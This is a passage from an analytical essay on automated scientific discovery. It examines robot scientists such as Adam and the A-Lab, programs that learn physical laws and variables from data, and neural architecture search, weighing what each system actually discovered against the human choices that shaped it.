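BACON, AM and HR worked on data that people gave them or on objects they could compute. Ross King and his colleagues at Aberystwyth University in Wales built a machine, Adam, that could also collect its own evidence. Adam combines software for forming hypotheses with robot arms, incubators and a freezer full of yeast strains. Yong (2009), in *Enter Adam, the Robot Scientist*, reports that it is about the size of a small van and runs more than 1,000 experiments a day. In April 2009 King's group announced that Adam had found new facts about the genes of baker's yeast.

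### From a missing gene to an experiment

A yeast cell depends on thousands of chemical reactions, many of which need an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a particular reaction. Genes carry the instructions for making enzymes. For some reactions in yeast, biochemists had good evidence that an enzyme existed but did not know which gene encoded it. King's group calls these orphan enzymes, and Adam's task was to find their genes. The group's *Supporting Online Material* for its 2009 report describes the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

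1. Adam starts with a logical model of yeast metabolism, in which reactions connect chemical compounds and each reaction has an enzyme. It lists the enzymes that have no gene.
2. It works out what would happen without each of these enzymes. If the model then has no route from the starting compounds to the ones the cell needs, the loss should affect growth.
3. It looks up genes that encode the same kind of enzyme in other species and searches the yeast genome for similar sequences.
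4. It proposes that each of the best matches encodes the orphan enzyme.
5. It chooses compounds that are within two reactions of the enzyme in the model and that the laboratory has in stock.
6. The robot grows normal yeast and a strain without the candidate gene, with and without one of these compounds.
7. Statistical software tests whether the missing gene changed the yeast's response to the compound.
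8. Adam moves on to another compound or gene and repeats the cycle.

Similar sequences are a good guide to function because species inherit genes from common ancestors, and a gene that has kept its sequence has often kept its function. Logicians use the term abduction for this kind of inference, from an observation to a possible explanation. Such inferences can easily be wrong, so Adam needs the growth tests to check them.

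Each test compares two differences. Suppose adding lysine makes normal yeast grow 1 per cent faster but makes the strain without the gene grow 6 per cent faster. The gene then seems to have something to do with lysine. The test needs both strains because lysine might help any yeast, and it needs to measure growth with and without lysine because losing a gene can slow growth for many reasons.

The real differences were small, so Adam needed many repeats. A 96-well plate has room for 24 copies of each of the four combinations of strain and liquid. The software trained decision trees to distinguish the two strains' responses, then estimated how often they would do as well with the labels shuffled. For the gene YER152C, the trees were right 74 per cent of the time, and the estimated probability of doing so well by chance was about 3 per cent.

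King's group also had Adam repeat a study that a less automated robot had done on genes with known functions. Adam did slightly better. The test showed that Adam could run the whole cycle, but on a problem that people had already solved.

### Three genes for one enzyme

The enzyme 2-aminoadipate transaminase helps fungi make lysine. Biochemists had studied it since the 1950s because of its role in making antibiotics and because it might be a target for antifungal drugs. In the 1960s they found that yeast has at least two versions of the enzyme, but it remained unclear which genes encode them.

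Adam's database contained only one gene for this enzyme, from the rat. The similarity search found three possible counterparts in yeast, called YER152C, YJL060W and YGL202W. Adam therefore had three hypotheses and three suitable compounds to test them with. The growth results supported all three hypotheses.

Because growth is only indirect evidence, King's group then purified the proteins that the three genes encode and tested them directly. All three could carry out the reaction. The researchers also found that yeast lacking both YGL202W and YJL060W could not survive, as one might expect if each gene can partly make up for the loss of the other. But in yeast already lacking YJL060W, removing YER152C as well made little difference. The group concluded that YJL060W encodes the enzyme and that YER152C probably does too.

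Another group had shown in 1998 that the protein made by YGL202W has this activity, and KEGG, a public database of genes and reactions, already listed the connection, so Adam confirmed a known result. Yong's statement that nobody had found a gene for the enzyme is too strong. In total, Adam contributed one well-supported new gene, one probable new gene and this confirmation.

### What "12 out of 20" means

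Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes, and the usual summary is that its experiments confirmed 12. This makes it sound as if the other eight failed, but most of them were correct:

| Outcome | Hypotheses |
|---|---|
| New, with support from the growth tests | 12 |
| Already had good evidence in the literature | 6 |
| New, but the growth evidence was too weak | 1 |
| Had support from the growth tests but was probably wrong | 1 |

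King's group found the six known cases when it checked the literature after the experiments. Adam had treated these enzymes as orphans because its database was incomplete. Colton had a similar problem when the encyclopedia of integer sequences did not contain the tau numbers. Adam's mistake also provided an unplanned test, because the correct genes were already known. Adam had proposed the right gene each time, although its growth evidence for one of them was weak.

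Chance is unlikely to explain most of the 12 new results, since the estimated probability of getting them by chance was below one in a thousand for eight of them. But the group tested purified proteins only for 2-aminoadipate transaminase, so only two of the 12 have this more direct support. The University of Cambridge (2009), where some of the researchers worked, announced that manual experiments had confirmed Adam's hypotheses as "both novel and correct", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports for the other ten.

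Adam was probably wrong when it proposed that a gene called BCY1 encodes the enzyme glutaminase. All 11 compounds predicted to affect the strain without BCY1 did so, a result very unlikely to be due to chance. But biologists already had good evidence that BCY1 encodes part of a system that controls other enzymes, which could explain the same growth pattern. Adam's model had no control mechanisms, so it could not represent this explanation. King's group leaves open the possibility that BCY1 does both jobs.

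People had missed the 12 links partly because yeast has spare copies of many genes. Of the 20 genes Adam tested, 14 have close relatives elsewhere in the genome. If a biologist deletes one copy and another does much the same job, the yeast still grows, with only slight differences. Researchers had already found most of the genes whose loss has an obvious effect. Detecting the rest took precise measurements and many repeats, which is work that suits a robot.

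Researchers can also miss a gene's second function because the gene is already labelled with another. Biologists had listed two of the genes, SOL3 and SOL4, as encoding a different enzyme from the one Adam proposed. The two enzymes are chemically similar, and the experiments behind the existing label may not have been able to distinguish them.

### What people fixed in advance

Every hypothesis about an orphan enzyme had the form "gene G encodes enzyme E". The *Protocol for Hypothesis Generation by BioInformatics*, one of the project's technical documents, defines a hypothesis as the mapping of one yeast gene to one class of enzyme. Adam chose promising pairs and tested them, but it could not propose other kinds of hypothesis, such as that one gene controls another or that biochemists should divide a class of enzyme in two.

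People also designed the search for promising cells. Their first program for comparing sequences tended to miss distantly related ones, so they replaced it with a more sensitive program. Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir at Cambridge helped build the model of metabolism and designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth conditions. *Supporting Online Material for the paper "The Automation of Science"* credits Adam with "automated experimentation" and the human authors with the software, the bioinformatics and the statistics.

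Adam's results are therefore new facts but contain no new concepts, not even definitional extensions. The finding "YER152C encodes 2-aminoadipate transaminase", for example, uses only terms that were in the program from the start. HR, by contrast, introduced a new term when it defined refactorable numbers, and people then had to find out what was true of them.

### Modest, but still new knowledge

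King described Adam's results as modest but real. "It would be publishable," he is quoted as saying in Discover's *I, for One, Welcome Our New Robot Scientist Overlords*. He also admitted that he would probably have achieved more by spending the money on human biologists, and compared Adam to the first cars, which were poor value compared with horses.

Yong raises the objection that the answers were already hidden in the information Adam had, a version of Ada Lovelace's remark that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do. The objection fairly describes how Adam formed its hypotheses, because anyone could have found the similarities in the sequence data. But those data could not settle whether a hypothesis was true. Confirming one required the yeast to grow differently, and for one of the new hypotheses the difference was too weak to count as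 confirmation. Adam's facts are therefore less implicit in its starting point than HR's results, since everything true of refactorable numbers follows from their definition.

The physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams made a more ambitious objection in a letter to *Science*. They argued that machines might contribute to normal science, Kuhn's term for work within an accepted framework, but that "we see no mechanism by which they could create a Kuhnian revolution" (quoted in *Communications of the ACM*). They also thought normal science does little to advance knowledge.

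Byrne, Liakata and colleagues (2009), from King's group, reply in *Make way for robot scientists* that this dismisses most of science as unimportant. They agree that nobody can currently automate revolutionary science, but argue that a mechanism may exist even if a critic can't imagine one. They propose gradual improvement. Chess programs improved slowly until they could beat the world's best players, and the group sees a similar continuum from today's robot scientists, through most human scientists, up to Darwin and Newton.

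The reply is right about normal science, and the 12 genes are good examples of its value. The comparison with chess is weaker. Beginners and champions play by the same rules, including what counts as winning, so a program can improve without changing the game. Newton and Darwin also changed which questions scientists in their fields asked and what would count as an answer. A better version of Adam might fill in the table of genes and enzymes perfectly and still have no way to replace it. Progress like Adam's is therefore little evidence against Anderson and Abrahams, though this doesn't prove them right about all machines.

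King himself later told Communications of the ACM that Adam knew more facts than any human but lacked a deep understanding of biology, which he thought necessary for using concepts in new ways.

### Eve and Genesis

King's second robot, Eve, looks for drugs. When the group announced its plans in 2009, it intended to target malaria and schistosomiasis, a tropical disease caused by parasitic worms. Discover's *The Robot Scientists Are Coming. But That's Not a Bad Thing* also describes Eve as built to search for malaria drugs. Such a drug would matter far more to most people than the gene for a yeast enzyme, but it would be the same kind of discovery, because people can also write down the form of the statement, "compound C acts against parasite P", before the search begins.

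The abstract of a talk, *The Adam and Eve Robot Scientists for the Automated Discovery of Scientific Knowledge*, calls Adam the first machine to discover scientific knowledge autonomously. Meta-DENDRAL has some claim to have done so earlier, since its rules about steroids were new when they appeared in 1976. The stronger case for Adam is that it both formed new hypotheses and ran the experiments that supported them.

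Genesis, the next robot in the series, has a more open-ended task. In *Genesis*, Tiukova, Brunnsåker and colleagues (2024) plan to use it to improve whole-cell models with thousands of interacting parts. Its core hardware is 1,000 very small, computer-controlled vessels for growing cells. The team expects the finished system to start 1,000 cycles of hypothesis and experiment a day, and hopes to show that robots can investigate a field faster and more cheaply than people. Genesis was still under development in August 2024, so these figures were targets.

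Adam used its model to find gaps, whereas Genesis is meant to revise its model. One of Genesis's programs, LGEM+, uses abduction to suggest improvements to a model of metabolism. Tiukova and colleagues have written RIMBO, a formal vocabulary for describing the hundreds of thousands of model changes they expect. This gives Genesis many more kinds of hypothesis than "gene G encodes enzyme E". A result that this vocabulary could not describe would be better evidence of a new concept than any number of revisions that it could.

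### The A-Lab's 41 materials

The most disputed claim about an automated laboratory is that the A-Lab made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) made this claim and introduced the lab, which Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder's team built at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California.

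The targets came from the Materials Project, a database that includes compounds people have predicted by calculation but not yet made. Robots mixed and heated the ingredients, then scanned the powder with X-rays. A crystal scatters X-rays most strongly at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged. Software compared the measured pattern with the one expected for the target. If the attempt had failed, the software changed the recipe and the robots tried again.

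Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticized the A-Lab analysis online soon after the paper appeared. He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others on a full reanalysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu et al., 2024). They examined 43 compounds (the original 41 and two that had needed human help) and concluded that none was new when the A-Lab paper came out.

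The A-Lab team had classed 36 of these compounds as full successes. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four faults in 35 of them:

| Fault | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the X-ray pattern very badly | 18 |
| The team tested a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| A known disordered version exists, and nothing shows that the sample was ordered | 24 |
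| The reference database already contained the compound | 3 |

The most common fault comes from confusing ordered and disordered crystals. In an ordered crystal, each kind of atom has its own positions, while in a disordered one, two kinds share the same positions at random, as sodium and potassium do in a crystal that mixes their chlorides. The predicted structures were all ordered, so a known disordered compound could look new only because the prediction had given each kind of atom its own positions.

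One example is Mg₃NiO₄. In the predicted structure, magnesium and nickel atoms occupy separate positions, which should produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees. The measured pattern has no such peak and looks like that of a mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for many years.

The size of the crystal's repeating unit supports this explanation. Its edge measures 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, and in a mixture it should lie between them in proportion to the composition. The A-Lab's value was 4.203. This gives a magnesium share of

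(4.203 − 4.172) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.74

The recipe called for three magnesium atoms to every nickel atom, so magnesium's share of the two was 0.75. The robots had apparently mixed the ingredients correctly and made a known material.

Other cases are less certain. Five of the claimed compounds contain lead and antimony and closely resemble disordered compounds that chemists described in the 1980s. They are also related to Naples yellow, a pigment whose variants the ancient Egyptians used. For the version with tin, the ordered and disordered structures have almost identical X-ray patterns, so the scan could not distinguish them. Leeman and colleagues choose the known compound because it is the simpler explanation. They also had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, and they don't claim that their fits are final. For some compounds, "not new" therefore means that nobody has shown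 them to be new, which is still a serious problem for a paper that announced 41 discoveries.

Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World (2024) that she found the A-Lab's approach very interesting but agreed with the main criticism. She said the software had not recognized that one element can randomly replace another, so it mistook a change in composition for a new compound. She thought such a laboratory still needed a knowledgeable person to work out what it had made.

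Ceder had replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. He posted more data and argued that they confirmed the A-Lab had made the compounds in the paper. He accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a test of automation, but it doesn't settle whether the materials were new, because a compound can match its target's formula and still be a known disordered material. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026), the paper was later corrected after outside researchers questioned the novelty of the materials and the evidence for them.

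The A-Lab's selection rule had made the dispute likely. The team treated a compound as new if the Materials Project listed it and the main database of known crystal structures did not. But the Materials Project contains no disordered compounds, and the crystal structure database is missing many of them. Even with complete databases, someone would have to decide how different a material must be to count as new. The proportions of a mixture can vary continuously, and chemists may disagree about whether a tenth more potassium makes a different material.

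Adam's mistake about BCY1 had much the same cause. The metabolic model left out control mechanisms, just as the predicted crystal structures left out disorder. In both cases, the system could not state the likely explanation as a hypothesis. Human experts found the errors because they already knew about control mechanisms and disorder and could consider them as explanations.

### Faster laboratories

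Scientific American reported that by 2026 the A-Lab was working roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher and used an AI agent to interpret results and propose the next experiments. People still set the direction of its research. That year, the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks also connected its robots to an OpenAI agent and asked the agent to find cheaper ways of making proteins without living cells. After more than 36,000 different reactions, the team reported a cost 40 per cent below a published benchmark. This is a useful new result, but people had chosen both the process and the measure of success.

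Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, which develops AI for scientific reasoning, argues that most Nobel-level discoveries are limited by intelligence rather than by the number of experiments. Lila has a commercial interest in this view, but Adam's record gives it some support. Speed and precision helped Adam find genes that people had missed, but they did not help with BCY1, where more growth tests of the same kind would probably have kept confirming the wrong answer.

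## Physics programs that learn laws and variables from data

BACON could find a law only after someone had chosen the variables in its data table. Later programs search far larger sets of formulas, and some start from raw positions or video and form their own variables. Their designers still had to choose what the programs observed and predicted and how to score candidates, and these choices can favour a particular law as strongly as a good choice of variables can.

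### Conserved quantities from pendulums

Ordinary regression fits the constants, such as the slope of a straight line, in a formula that someone has chosen. Symbolic regression also searches for the formula. Typically, the program starts with random formulas, scores how well they fit the data, then combines and alters the best ones over many generations.

Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson made the method famous in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009). Their program analyzed recordings of moving pendulums and oscillators and recovered conserved quantities (those that stay constant as a system moves, such as total energy).

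BACON's rule of accepting any constant column would not work here, because a program that can build any formula soon finds ones that are constant for trivial reasons. For example, sin²θ + cos²θ is 1 for every angle θ. A formula therefore also had to predict how the variables change relative to each other. If f depends on position x and velocity v and stays constant, then

dx/dv = −(∂f/∂v)/(∂f/∂x).

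The left side comes from the data and the right side from the formula. Suppose a ball of 1 kilogram oscillates on a spring with a stiffness of 4 newtons per metre. At 0.3 metres from its resting point, moving outwards at 0.8 metres per second, it is slowing at 1.2 metres per second squared, so dx/dv is 0.8/(−1.2), or −0.67. The formula v² + 4x² also gives −0.67, but v² + x² gives −2.67, so the program would reject the second formula.

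Schmidt and Lipson said that their program had no prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, dispute this. They first show that the published scoring rule for systems with more than two variables can't have produced the results. Write r for the measured dx/dy of any two variables. The rule compares r with

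(∂f/∂y + r ∂f/∂x) / (∂f/∂x + (1/r) ∂f/∂y).

The numerator is always r times the denominator, so every formula gets a perfect score. *Science*, which had published the original paper, rejected the comment, but anyone can check this step.

They then work out which rule Schmidt and Lipson probably used. For a position x, its velocity v and the acceleration a, one version requires

a ∂f/∂v + v ∂f/∂x = 0.

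Energy satisfies this condition because of Hamilton's equations, a standard formulation of mechanics. Another version of the condition, with a minus sign, amounts to Newton's second law in simple cases but would fail for the double pendulum, which has a second arm hanging from the first. This may explain why Schmidt and Lipson found that system's energy but not its Lagrangian, the kinetic energy minus the potential energy.

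The objection is weak for a single ball on a spring, where the condition requires only that f stay constant over time. It is stronger for two balls joined by a spring. When the condition is applied to the position and velocity of one ball, the total energy satisfies it but the total momentum does not, although both stay constant. Scoring formulas this way therefore favours energy from the start.

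In 2020 Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark's AI Feynman combined symbolic regression with neural networks and used properties that many physics formulas share, such as symmetry. It recovered all 100 equations in a test set from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, while earlier software had recovered 71 of them.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* that people had supplied the variables in both projects. The paper, which Lipson co-wrote, says that his earlier program assumed inputs such as the angle and angular velocity of a pendulum's arm.

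### SciNet and the angles of Mars

*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) describes SciNet, a neural network that forms its own variables. Its first half, the encoder, turns observations into a few numbers. Its second half, the decoder, uses only those numbers to answer a question, such as where a pendulum will be in eight seconds. Training adjusts both halves until the answers are accurate.

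The decoder gets information about the observations only through the few numbers in the middle, so training favours an encoder that keeps only what is needed to answer the question.

In one test, SciNet received 50 successive positions of a damped pendulum and could store three numbers. It used one for the stiffness and another for the damping, and left the third almost constant. In a second test, on two colliding particles, it could store only one number, and used it for their total angular momentum.

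The simulated data made these results easier to reach. In the pendulum test, the mass, amplitude and starting phase never changed, while stiffness and damping varied independently. The training score also penalized overlap between the stored numbers. Iten and colleagues acknowledge that SciNet found the textbook variables under the assumption that those variables were sampled without correlation. If stiffer springs had usually come with more damping, storing the two separately would have had less benefit.

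SciNet's best-known test used the angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth. SciNet was given both angles at one moment and had to predict them for up to 50 weeks. It could store only two numbers, and each could change only by a fixed amount every week. After training, its error was below 0.4 per cent of a full circle, and the two numbers were linear combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun.

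The result depended heavily on the rule about adding a constant. Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes appears to move backwards, so its angle does not grow steadily. Seen from the Sun, Earth advances by about 6.9 degrees a week and Mars by about 3.7. Both angles fit the rule perfectly. Their sum, which grows by about 10.6 degrees a week, also fits, so the network could store mixtures of the two.

The angles grow steadily only because the simulation gave both planets circular orbits at constant speed. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024), which repeats the set-up, states that the hidden quantities must evolve uniformly over time. The real Mars has a noticeably elliptical orbit and moves faster when it is nearer the Sun. For systems without such a simple rule, Iten and colleagues suggest trying increasingly complex rules until the network succeeds.

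"Discovering Physical Concepts with Neural Networks" compares SciNet's result to Copernicus's conclusion that the planets go round the Sun. I think this claims too much. One of the two angles SciNet found, Earth's direction from the Sun, was nearly in the input already, since it is exactly opposite to the Sun's direction from Earth, so only the angle of Mars was new.

Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy can use the same two angles. The arrow from Earth to Mars is the sum of two others:

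Earth to Mars = Earth to Sun + Sun to Mars

In Copernicus's model, this describes two planets circling the Sun. Adding the arrows in the other order gives Ptolemy's model, in which Mars moves on a small circle whose centre moves along a larger circle round Earth. If the orbits are circular, the two models make the same predictions. SciNet found a useful change of variables, but its two numbers don't specify which body is at the centre.

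### Counting variables in a video

Chen and colleagues gave their program even less to start with. It worked from videos of nine physical systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and flames. Each frame contains 49,152 numbers (128 × 128 pixels in three colours), but a swinging pendulum can be described by two, its angle and angular velocity.

Their first network predicts the next two frames from the previous two. It needs a pair because a single frame does not show how fast anything is moving. This network also has a bottleneck, but a fairly wide one. When they narrowed it directly to the right number of variables, the predictions failed.

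They therefore estimated the number of variables from how the bottleneck values were arranged in space. Each pair of frames gives one point in that space, and the program measures how the number of neighbouring points grows with distance. If the points lie along a line, doubling the distance roughly doubles the number of neighbours. If they lie on a surface, the number grows about 4 times, and in four dimensions about 16 times. The estimates were close to the known values for systems physicists already understood. A second network then compressed the bottleneck values into that many variables.

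This method comes closest to choosing variables without people, but the results are hard to use as concepts. Knowing how many variables a system needs does not determine what they are, since infinitely many combinations of angle and angular velocity describe a pendulum equally well. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) shows that the learned variables can also form a highly disorganized space unless the designers add constraints that make them change smoothly.

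A learned variable is always a function of the pixels, so it counts as a definitional extension, though the formula defining it would be enormous. A person still has to recognize that a learned number behaves like an angle.

The method also can't count a property that stays the same throughout the videos, such as the length of a pendulum's arm or an object's mass. Physicists need the concept of mass mainly because they compare different objects in different experiments.

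### AI-Newton: concepts carried between experiments

Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Newton*, built a program that makes such comparisons and writes its concepts as explicit definitions. It worked on 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and slopes, repeating roughly this cycle:

1. Choose an experiment and a few known concepts, starting with experiments that take little time to analyse.
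2. Search for a combination of the concepts that stays constant or equals zero.
3. If a general law fails in this experiment, try to repair it by adding a simple term.
4. Discard laws that follow from simpler ones.
5. Define new concepts from the quantities that stay constant, so that later searches can use them.

AI-Newton defined velocity as the rate of change of position. One of its definitions of mass was based on how far a standard spring stretches when a ball hangs from it. Another was based on how quickly the ball oscillates on a spring. Physicists call these gravitational and inertial mass. AI-Newton found that the two always agreed and kept only one, though the equations that generated the data already made them equal.

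Its route to energy shows how the repairs work. In collisions between balls, the total of mv² stays the same. For a ball on a spring it does not, so the program adds a term for the stretched spring. With the ball from the earlier example, this gives:

| Distance from rest, x (m) | Speed, v (m/s) | mv² | kx² | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

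Here k is the stiffness of the spring. Physicists put ½ in front of both terms, so AI-Newton's laws differ from the usual ones by a factor of 2. Similar repairs added terms for gravity near the ground and between planets. In runs of up to 1,200 trials, the program found an average of about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including the conservation of energy and Newton's second law.

Fang and colleagues describe this as discovery without prior physical knowledge. AI-Newton did start without mass, force or energy, but they gave it a lot of structure:

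- objects already sorted into types, with measurements of position, distance, spring length and time
- the geometry of each experiment, such as which spring joins which balls
- arithmetic and derivatives
- templates for concepts, including totals over all objects, universal constants and properties that belong to a single object
- two forms of law, "this stays constant" and "this equals zero"
- an operation that turns potential energy into the force along a slope

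AI-Newton's template for properties of single objects serves much the same purpose as BACON's intrinsic properties. AI-Newton improves on BACON because it can define mass in one experiment, use the value in others and automatically select which concepts to combine. Its concept of mass is still a definitional extension combined with an empirical law, as BACON's concept of specific heat was.

The choice of experiments also helped, because they involved only elastic forces and gravity, which conserve the total of kinetic and potential energy. With friction, no potential energy term could have made the law hold, and the program had no temperature measurements from which to develop a concept of heat. Fang and colleagues also say that ideas such as inertia and the principles of quantum mechanics are hard to express as pure formulas, and suggest adding natural language to the system.

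### Predicting orbits without finding Newton's law

Kepler described the orbits of planets accurately without Newton's concept of gravitational force. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits would also learn Newton's mechanics. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

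They then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. They gave it 1 per cent of the true forces for our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they used symbolic regression to find a formula for the forces the network predicted. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Each of five samples of solar systems gave a different formula, and none matched Newton's law.

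One of the five was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Its value always lies between 0.54 and 1, whereas 1/r² varies by a factor of almost 20,000 over the range of orbit sizes in the simulations. The result shows that the predicted forces followed no simple law like Newton's. It doesn't show that the network had learned this formula, because symbolic regression returns some formula for any set of numbers.

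In the larger test, Vafa and colleagues included two true force values from each solar system they tested, which is enough to determine the effect of the masses. Without those values, the test might have been unfair, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit in these simulations. They also gave the masses, relative positions and velocities to a simple comparison model. It predicted the forces well, and symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law.

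A similar experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such networks instead learn enough to do the task they were trained on. After training on sequences of moves, a network often reconstructed the board wrongly but still got the set of legal next moves right. SciNet's bottleneck likewise keeps enough information for its task, and a network can predict orbits accurately without using forces if it can continue an ellipse.

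Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that different training choices change the result. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as separate symbols, like words, so at the start of training neighbouring bins were no more alike than distant ones. A network needs accurate distances to compute 1/r², but Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had recovered only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud.

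They replaced the bins with ordinary coordinates. Small errors then built up until predicted planets fell into the Sun or flew away, but adding random noise to the positions during training largely solved this. Finally, they varied how many past positions the network could use, and checked how well its internal values matched force and the measurements of an ellipse:

| Past positions available | Match with force (R²) | Match with ellipse (R²) |
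|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

There is a simple reason why two positions favour force. For a short time step Δt, Newton's mechanics gives approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, so the network only has to work out the acceleration. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's law requires only two. Their choice assumes much less than building in the law would, but it helps the network in much the same way as SciNet's rule of adding a constant.

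Their test was also easier because the Sun's pull had the same strength in every simulation, so the network had to learn how force depends on distance but not on mass. They looked for force inside the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network would use force on a new task. Vafa and colleagues had already warned that a quantity can be readable from a network's internal values even if the network doesn't rely on it. Liu and colleagues speculate that their Newtonian network would work better in unfamiliar situations, but they would need a test like Vafa's to show it.

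The network given 100 past positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Someone choosing the more accurate network would therefore have picked Kepler's version over Newton's.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing what to look for. They could find force because they could calculate it from Newton's law and compare it with the network's internal values. In an unfamiliar system, a person or another program would have to pick out the important quantity without knowing its formula.

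## Neural architecture search and AutoML-Zero: programs that design learning algorithms

People designed the neural networks that learned physics from data. Since 2016, researchers have automated part of that design work with programs that search for a network's structure or for the rule that trains it. Lenat thought discovery programs did best where they could simulate their experiments. Machine learning suits them even better, because the object of study is itself a program, so the computer can run the actual experiment instead of a simulation.

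### Choosing a network from a menu

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple calculations. Training adjusts the numbers in these calculations, called weights, to reduce the network's errors. Training does not change the architecture, which includes the number and type of layers and the connections between them. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides an automated search for an architecture into a search space, a search method and an evaluation method.

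The field grew quickly after Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, searched for networks that classify tiny pictures. Their search had these parts:

- **Search space:** Each layer moves a set of filters across the picture. A filter's height and width could each be 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels, and a layer could have 24, 36, 48 or 64 filters. This gives 64 kinds of layer and about 10²⁷ networks with 15 layers, even before the program chooses shortcuts between layers.
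- **Search method:** A second network, the controller, wrote each design as a list of choices. When a design did well, training made the controller more likely to repeat those choices.
- **Evaluator:** The system trained each design on 45,000 pictures and measured its accuracy on 5,000 others.

The search trained 12,800 networks. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), this took 800 graphics processors three to four weeks. The best final network misclassified 3.65 per cent of the test pictures. DenseNet, a leading hand-designed network, misclassified 3.74 per cent in one version and 3.46 per cent in another.

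People did some of this work. After the search had finished, Zoph and Le reduced the error of the network it found from 4.47 to 3.65 per cent by adding 40 filters to every layer. They had also decided where to put two layers that shrink the image. In a simpler design, removing the shortcuts between layers raised the error from 5.50 to 7.97 per cent, but these shortcuts were among the search's options only because people had already used them successfully in networks such as ResNet.

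Zoph and Le also searched for a recurrent cell, a small unit that a network applies repeatedly as it reads text. Each step in the cell added or multiplied two inputs, then applied one of four functions. They gave the cell a memory variable because the LSTM, the standard hand-designed cell, has one. The best cell they found resembled an LSTM in its first few steps, and networks built with it predicted words better than earlier networks.

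### Random search comes close

Many later methods searched for one small cell, which people then stacked in a fixed pattern. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a version for images that uses two kinds of cell, a Normal Cell and a Reduction Cell. Searching for a cell on a small image dataset and reusing it on a large one saves much computation.

Li and Talwalkar asked whether such spaces needed a clever search method at all. In one of their tests, a recurrent cell had eight nodes, each applying one of four functions to the output of one earlier node, which allows 8! × 4⁸, or about 2.6 billion, cells. They picked cells at random and used two ways of saving time, stopping the training of weaker cells early and letting all the cells share one set of weights.

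The results below are perplexities on a standard word-prediction test. A perplexity of 60 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better.

| Cell | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's cell, in a network of similar size | 64.0 |
| Ordinary LSTM with newer training methods | 57.3 |
| Random search, stopping early | 56.4 |
| ENAS, a cheaper successor to Zoph and Le's method | 56.3 |
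| DARTS, which searches with gradients | 55.7 |
| Random search, sharing weights | 55.5 |
| LSTM with a different output layer, designed by hand | 54.4 |

When Li and Talwalkar repeated their random search with shared weights, they got a perplexity of 56.5, so random search's small lead over DARTS may be luck. They also could not reproduce the ENAS result from the published code. Still, random search did about as well as much more complicated methods.

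Random search had looked worse in earlier papers partly because they tried very few random cells, only one for ENAS and eight for DARTS. The random search with early stopping tried over 300. The chance that 300 random picks include at least one of the best 1 per cent of cells is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Random search will therefore do well if the best 1 per cent are all nearly as good as the single best cell, which seems to have been true here.

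Much of the credit therefore belongs to whoever defined the space, because a space full of good cells makes the search easy. Better training also mattered, since the ordinary LSTM, with no new cell, achieved most of the improvement from 64.0 to about 56. The result doesn't hold for every space. Zoph and Le report that their controller clearly beat random search in a space of about 6 × 10¹⁶ cells.

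### AutoML-Zero: evolving a learning algorithm

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, tried to do without a menu of network parts. Their system evolves whole learning algorithms, each a program with three functions:

- Setup runs once and stores starting values in memory.
- Predict receives an example, such as a picture, and writes down a prediction.
- Learn receives the correct answer and can change what is in memory.

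Each instruction applies one of 65 mathematical operations to single numbers, vectors (lists of numbers) or matrices (tables of numbers). Real and colleagues picked the operations by imagining a school curriculum that stops just before calculus. The list excludes ready-made network layers and derivatives.

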